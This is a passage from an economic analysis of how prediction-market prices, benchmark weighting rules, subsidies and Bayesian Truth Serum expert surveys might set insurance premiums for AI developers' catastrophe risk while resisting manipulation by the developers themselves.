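The administrator can deter everyone only if the largest outside stake is no more than γ times the total trading volume. The developer's stake is $100 billion per dollar of price movement. If it loses exactly the distortion on each contract, γ is 1 and deterrence requires a volume of 100 billion contracts, the same as the break-even open interest at zero interest. At 4% interest, the developer loses 4.5 cents for a half-cent distortion, so γ is 9 and the necessary volume falls to about 11 billion.

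Even when a rule can deter all manipulation, it may not give the most accurate benchmark. If nobody manipulated, the administrator in this model would do best to weight all trades equally, since each price is equally informative. But equal weights let someone shift the benchmark with a small, cheap trade, so the administrator has to give less weight to small trades, including honest ones. In an example with ten traders, a rule that deters all manipulation has a mean squared error (the average squared gap between the benchmark and the true value) of 0.167. A rule that lets one trader in five manipulate lowers it to 0.16.

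Another of their examples compares three ways of weighting trades.

| Weight of each trade | Traders who manipulate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The most accurate weights | 28% | 0.142 |
| Proportional to size up to a cap | 24% | 0.149 |
| Proportional to size | 7% | 0.19 |

The last row approximates the volume-weighted average price, a common benchmark in futures markets. This average is the best choice when traders can split a large order into small ones without the administrator noticing, as a developer with several accounts could. It cuts manipulation to a quarter of the level in the top row and raises the error by about a third.

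The results carry over to an AI premium only in part. The model assumes that traders are as likely to want a higher price as a lower one, so their distortions add noise but cancel out on average. Developers would all push the price in the same direction, so the government would bear the error every year. A volume-weighted average also works badly when hardly anyone besides the developer trades. Kalshi's AI pause contract had $4 of trading in one day, and in a market that small the average would mostly reflect the developer's own trades.

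The working paper largely leaves out collusion. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021), identifies the only weighted average of this type that withstands a certain form of collusion. Both papers are theoretical and include no trial against real manipulators.

### Reading the offers instead of the trades

In the laboratory market where manipulators distorted prices most, the standing bids and asks still contained some information about the true value. A government could base the premium on such bids and asks. This might work because, as Duffie and Dworczak describe, a dealer that must honour its quotes loses money whenever somebody accepts a false one. Somebody almost certainly will in a busy public order book, but a false quote may go unnoticed in a market where traders have to search for quotes.

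Their example of failure is ISDAFIX, a benchmark for interest-rate swaps that an administrator calculated from dealers' quotes. The CFTC found that a broker wanted to know how much "ammo" Deutsche Bank's traders had for moving the rate. "Ammo" presumably meant the losses they would accept on trades at distorted prices. Several banks together paid more than $600 million in fines.

Even without manipulation, the offers would give a poor estimate for a tail contract. If the exchange pays no interest on collateral, an informed buyer bids up to about 0.96 cents and an informed seller asks for at least 4.8 cents. The midpoint is 2.9 cents, which would make the premium almost three times what it should be.

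Basing the premium only on the bids would avoid that error, and the developer would have to sell to every higher bidder to lower the reading. If people had bids standing for 1 billion contracts at 1 cent, worth $10 million in total, clearing them would cost the developer about $40 million in interest, which would deter manipulation better than a cost of $300,000. But when few people were bidding, the reading and the premium would both be close to zero.

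### Slower premiums and reviews

The government could limit how fast the premium changes. If the premium could fall by at most 10% a year, a developer that pushed the price to half a cent would save $100 million in the first year instead of $500 million, and about $1.3 billion over five years instead of $2.5 billion.

The limit also lets the developer use a smaller push. Lowering the price to 0.9 cents earns the full first-year cut and costs about $42,500 if nobody trades back. Counter-traders have less reason to respond, because buying a contract worth 1 cent for 0.9 cents offers a gain of only 11%. Purchases of $22 million would make this push unprofitable, down from $56 million. But cautious traders following the Kelly rule would need a combined wealth of about $22 billion to buy that much, twice as much as before.

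Real changes in risk would also take longer to reach the premium. If the risk halved, the developer would overpay by $400 million in the first year. If the limit applied to rises too and the risk went from 1% to 5%, the premium would be $1.1 billion when it should be $5 billion. Limiting only the falls protects the government from that shortfall but rewards anyone who wants a high price, because the premium would take seven years to come back down after a manipulator doubled it once. None of the experiments or episodes above tested such limits against a manipulator, so the case for them rests on this arithmetic.

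If the market price only triggers an expert review, there is no incentive to push it down until the risk rises. Suppose experts have set the premium at $1 billion and will review it if the price of YES stays above 2 cents. The risk then rises to 3%, and the price rises with it. Pushing the price just below 2 cents and holding it there for a year costs under $200,000 if nobody trades against it, and prevents a review that would have added $2 billion to the premium.

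The government could also review some premiums at random, so that a low price never guaranteed avoiding a review. Random choices led to more wrong decisions in the experiment by Teschner and colleagues, but the decisions themselves were random in that experiment. The government would randomize only when experts reviewed a premium.

Another option is to base the premium on the experts' estimate or the market price, whichever is higher. Pushing the price below the experts' estimate would then gain the developer nothing. But the higher of two imperfect estimates is too high on average. If each typically misses by 0.2 percentage points, independently of the other, the premium would be about $110 million too high on average. An opponent of the developer could also double the premium by spending about $100,000 on YES, unless someone sold enough to bring the price back down.

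### Paying for a deeper market

A government that wants a price to be harder to move can pay for the depth itself, by running the automated market maker and accepting its losses. With the logarithmic rule, the operator's largest possible loss is

*b* × ln(1 / starting price of the outcome that happens).

If YES starts at 1 cent, that is 4.6 × *b* after a catastrophe and about 1% of *b* in a year without one.

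| *b* | Largest loss in a year without a catastrophe | Largest loss after a catastrophe | Developer's cost for the half-cent push |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $46 million | $300,000 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $4.6 billion | $30 million |
| $17 billion | $170 million | $78 billion | $500 million |

The option in the middle row is affordable and makes pushing the price a hundred times more expensive, but the developer still makes a net gain of $470 million. Only the option in the last row removes the developer's profit, but under it the government might owe traders $78 billion in the same year that it owed victims $100 billion.

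It would be far cheaper for the government to trade against manipulators by promising to buy up to 11 billion YES contracts whenever they sold at half a cent. It could lose at most about $56 million a year, and after a catastrophe it would collect up to $11 billion from the sellers' collateral. To make that promise sensibly, it would need its own estimate of the risk, and if it trusted that estimate, it could base the premium on it directly. The purchases make more sense as a backstop, using a rough official estimate to protect a more detailed market price.

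The exchange could help honest sellers of an overpriced contract without helping the developer by paying interest on collateral only for sales above a reference price, say 1 cent. A trader who sold at 4 cents would earn interest and could profit from correcting the price, while a developer selling at half a cent would earn none. The break-even would stay at 11 billion contracts instead of rising to 100 billion. But if the true risk fell below the reference price, honest sellers would earn no interest on the sales needed to bring the price the rest of the way down.

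A public guarantee that winning contracts will pay, even if the disaster shuts the exchange, would bring back buyers who doubt that they could collect. The government would take on the risk that the collateral is lost, up to $11 billion on 11 billion contracts. It could reduce that risk by requiring the exchange to hold the collateral in safe government debt.

Manifold and many laboratory markets run on automated market makers, and exchanges already pay interest. No one has yet tested whether a subsidy, selective interest or a guarantee would protect a tail contract from someone with a large outside stake.

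### A discount only for protection sold

Under the direct rule, the developer can sell a few million dollars of protection and receive a discount on $100 billion of cover. The government could make the discount depend on how much protection the developer sells:

premium = reference price × $100 billion − (reference price − sale price) × contracts sold.

If the reference price is accurate, the discount equals the developer's average trading loss, and the interest is additional. For example, if the reference price is 1 cent and the developer sells at half a cent, the average loss is half a cent per contract before interest.

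| Contracts sold | Discount | Average trading loss | Interest given up at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | $35,000 | $35,000 | $280,000 |
| 1 billion | $5 million | $5 million | $40 million |
| 100 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $4 billion |

To save the full $500 million, the developer has to sell 100 billion contracts and set aside enough money to pay out $100 billion after a catastrophe. Doing so provides private cover for the entire loss. A smaller sale earns a proportionately smaller discount, and the developer does not profit on average from a sale of any size.

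If ordinary traders buy the contracts, they collect the $100 billion and the government still has to pay the victims. Only contracts sold to the government or to a fund for victims should therefore count toward the discount. The fund would pay half a cent for a contract worth 1 cent, so the discount would cost the public nothing on average.

This arrangement protects victims even if the developer expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it. Such a developer would ignore the payout, so if the exchange paid the full market rate of interest, the developer would gain 1 cent per contract, half from the sale and half from the discount. But the collateral for the victims would already be in place, and the developer's lenders would bear the loss.

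The weak point is the reference price. If the government takes it from the same market, the developer can lower it with undeclared trades and keep the old saving. If an agency sets it once a year, the developer gets no credit for becoming safer between updates. Barring insured firms from trading also depends on finding hidden trades, though it lets the price respond to news. The discount rule has been argued for but not tried.

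### Paying experts for surprisingly common answers

Every remedy above that uses a reference price must get that price from outside the market. Trout's expert survey could supply it, or could replace the market altogether. The survey relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method from *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) that rewards people for answering honestly when nobody can check their answers.

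Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. Her answer then earns

score = ln(share who gave that answer / average share that respondents predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted, whether or not most people chose it. In the full version, respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

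The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose the question is whether the yearly risk of a $100 billion AI disaster exceeds 1%. An expert who thinks it does expects 60% of her colleagues to say yes, and expects those who disagree with her to predict only 40%. She therefore expects the average prediction to be about 51%, which would make "yes" more common than predicted. She expects to score about +0.16 if she says yes and −0.16 if she says no. By the same reasoning, an expert who thinks the risk is lower expects to score higher by saying no.

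A developer has another reason to say no. If the government averages the estimates of 100 experts, a developer that reports zero instead of 1% lowers the average by 0.01 percentage points and the premium by $10 million. If five developers share the premium equally, that developer saves $2 million. An honest answer earns 0.32 points more than a dishonest one in the example, so the government would have to pay more than $6 million per point to outweigh that saving.

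The very large rewards that Trout suggests look affordable in this example if only the five developers receive them, because independent experts don't have the same reason to lie. The rewards become expensive with a small panel, where each answer moves the average further. His alternative, leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee, works only if each developer has a separate fee. Either way, the payments reward honest opinions, which can still be wrong about an event that has never happened.

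### When the respondents coordinate

The guarantee of honesty holds only if each respondent believes that enough of the others are honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, acknowledge other equilibria, in which people's best response to each other is not to tell the truth. For this reason, Trout wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents. But independent evaluators who want to keep their access to developers' systems have a reason to understate the risk.

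Respondents could also agree on their answers beforehand. Trout would fine those who do and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. He would also forbid participants to survey experts shortly before the official survey, because the method depends on predictions that come from each person's private information. If everybody had just seen the same poll, their own opinions would tell them little more about what others think.

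That condition would be hard to keep. Trout himself cites a published survey of thousands of AI researchers, and a prediction market on the same catastrophe would similarly show every respondent a running summary of what others believed. The market might therefore weaken a survey that a government used to check it, though probably less if few experts took the market seriously.

The method also needs a large pool of respondents, which the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a major drawback. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, however, the scores favoured honest answers at every sample size from ten upwards. Those respondents were judging whether they recognised a name, whereas few people can say anything useful about the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe.

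### Tests of the truth serum

Weaver and Prelec asked people which of a list of names and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so claims to recognise those measured dishonesty or carelessness. The first experiment had 133 participants. Some could win $25 for a high truth-serum score, some earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, and some had both incentives.

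| Incentive | Invented items recognised, first experiment | Invented items recognised, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Payment for claiming recognition | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

The second experiment, with 117 people online, raised the payment for each claim to 25 cents and showed participants their score after every answer. In both experiments, the truth serum still worked when participants were also paid directly for lying. But the researchers had set the payments so that honesty earned more. In the first experiment, someone with both incentives could gain about $4.17 by claiming to recognise everything, against an expected $8.33 for telling the truth. The result supports Trout's claim that large enough payments can outweigh a reason to lie, but it does not show that the method works when lying pays more than honesty.

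Other tests are mixed. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that the method improved honesty in large surveys where the researchers knew how honest answers should be distributed overall. *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) used truth-telling incentives with more than 2,000 psychologists, who then admitted to more questionable research practices. These respondents were experts, but they were reporting their past behavior, not forecasting. *Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) found that incentives had no effect on answers about health and happiness when those answers were already good, but helped somewhat when pre-selected answers had biased them.

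The most recent of these tests, *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), found evidence against the method. It randomly assigned 877 people to a survey with or without truth-serum payments and asked how far they agreed with socially undesirable statements. Neville and Williams had preregistered the prediction that the payments would make people admit to more, but people who received them admitted to less. Paying part of the bonus midway, to build trust, did not significantly help. Neville and Williams describe theirs as the second registered study to challenge the method. The bonuses came to at most £1, and participants may not have believed that a formula could detect honesty. A developer's finance department would study the formula much more closely, which could make the department more responsive to the payments and better at finding ways to game them.
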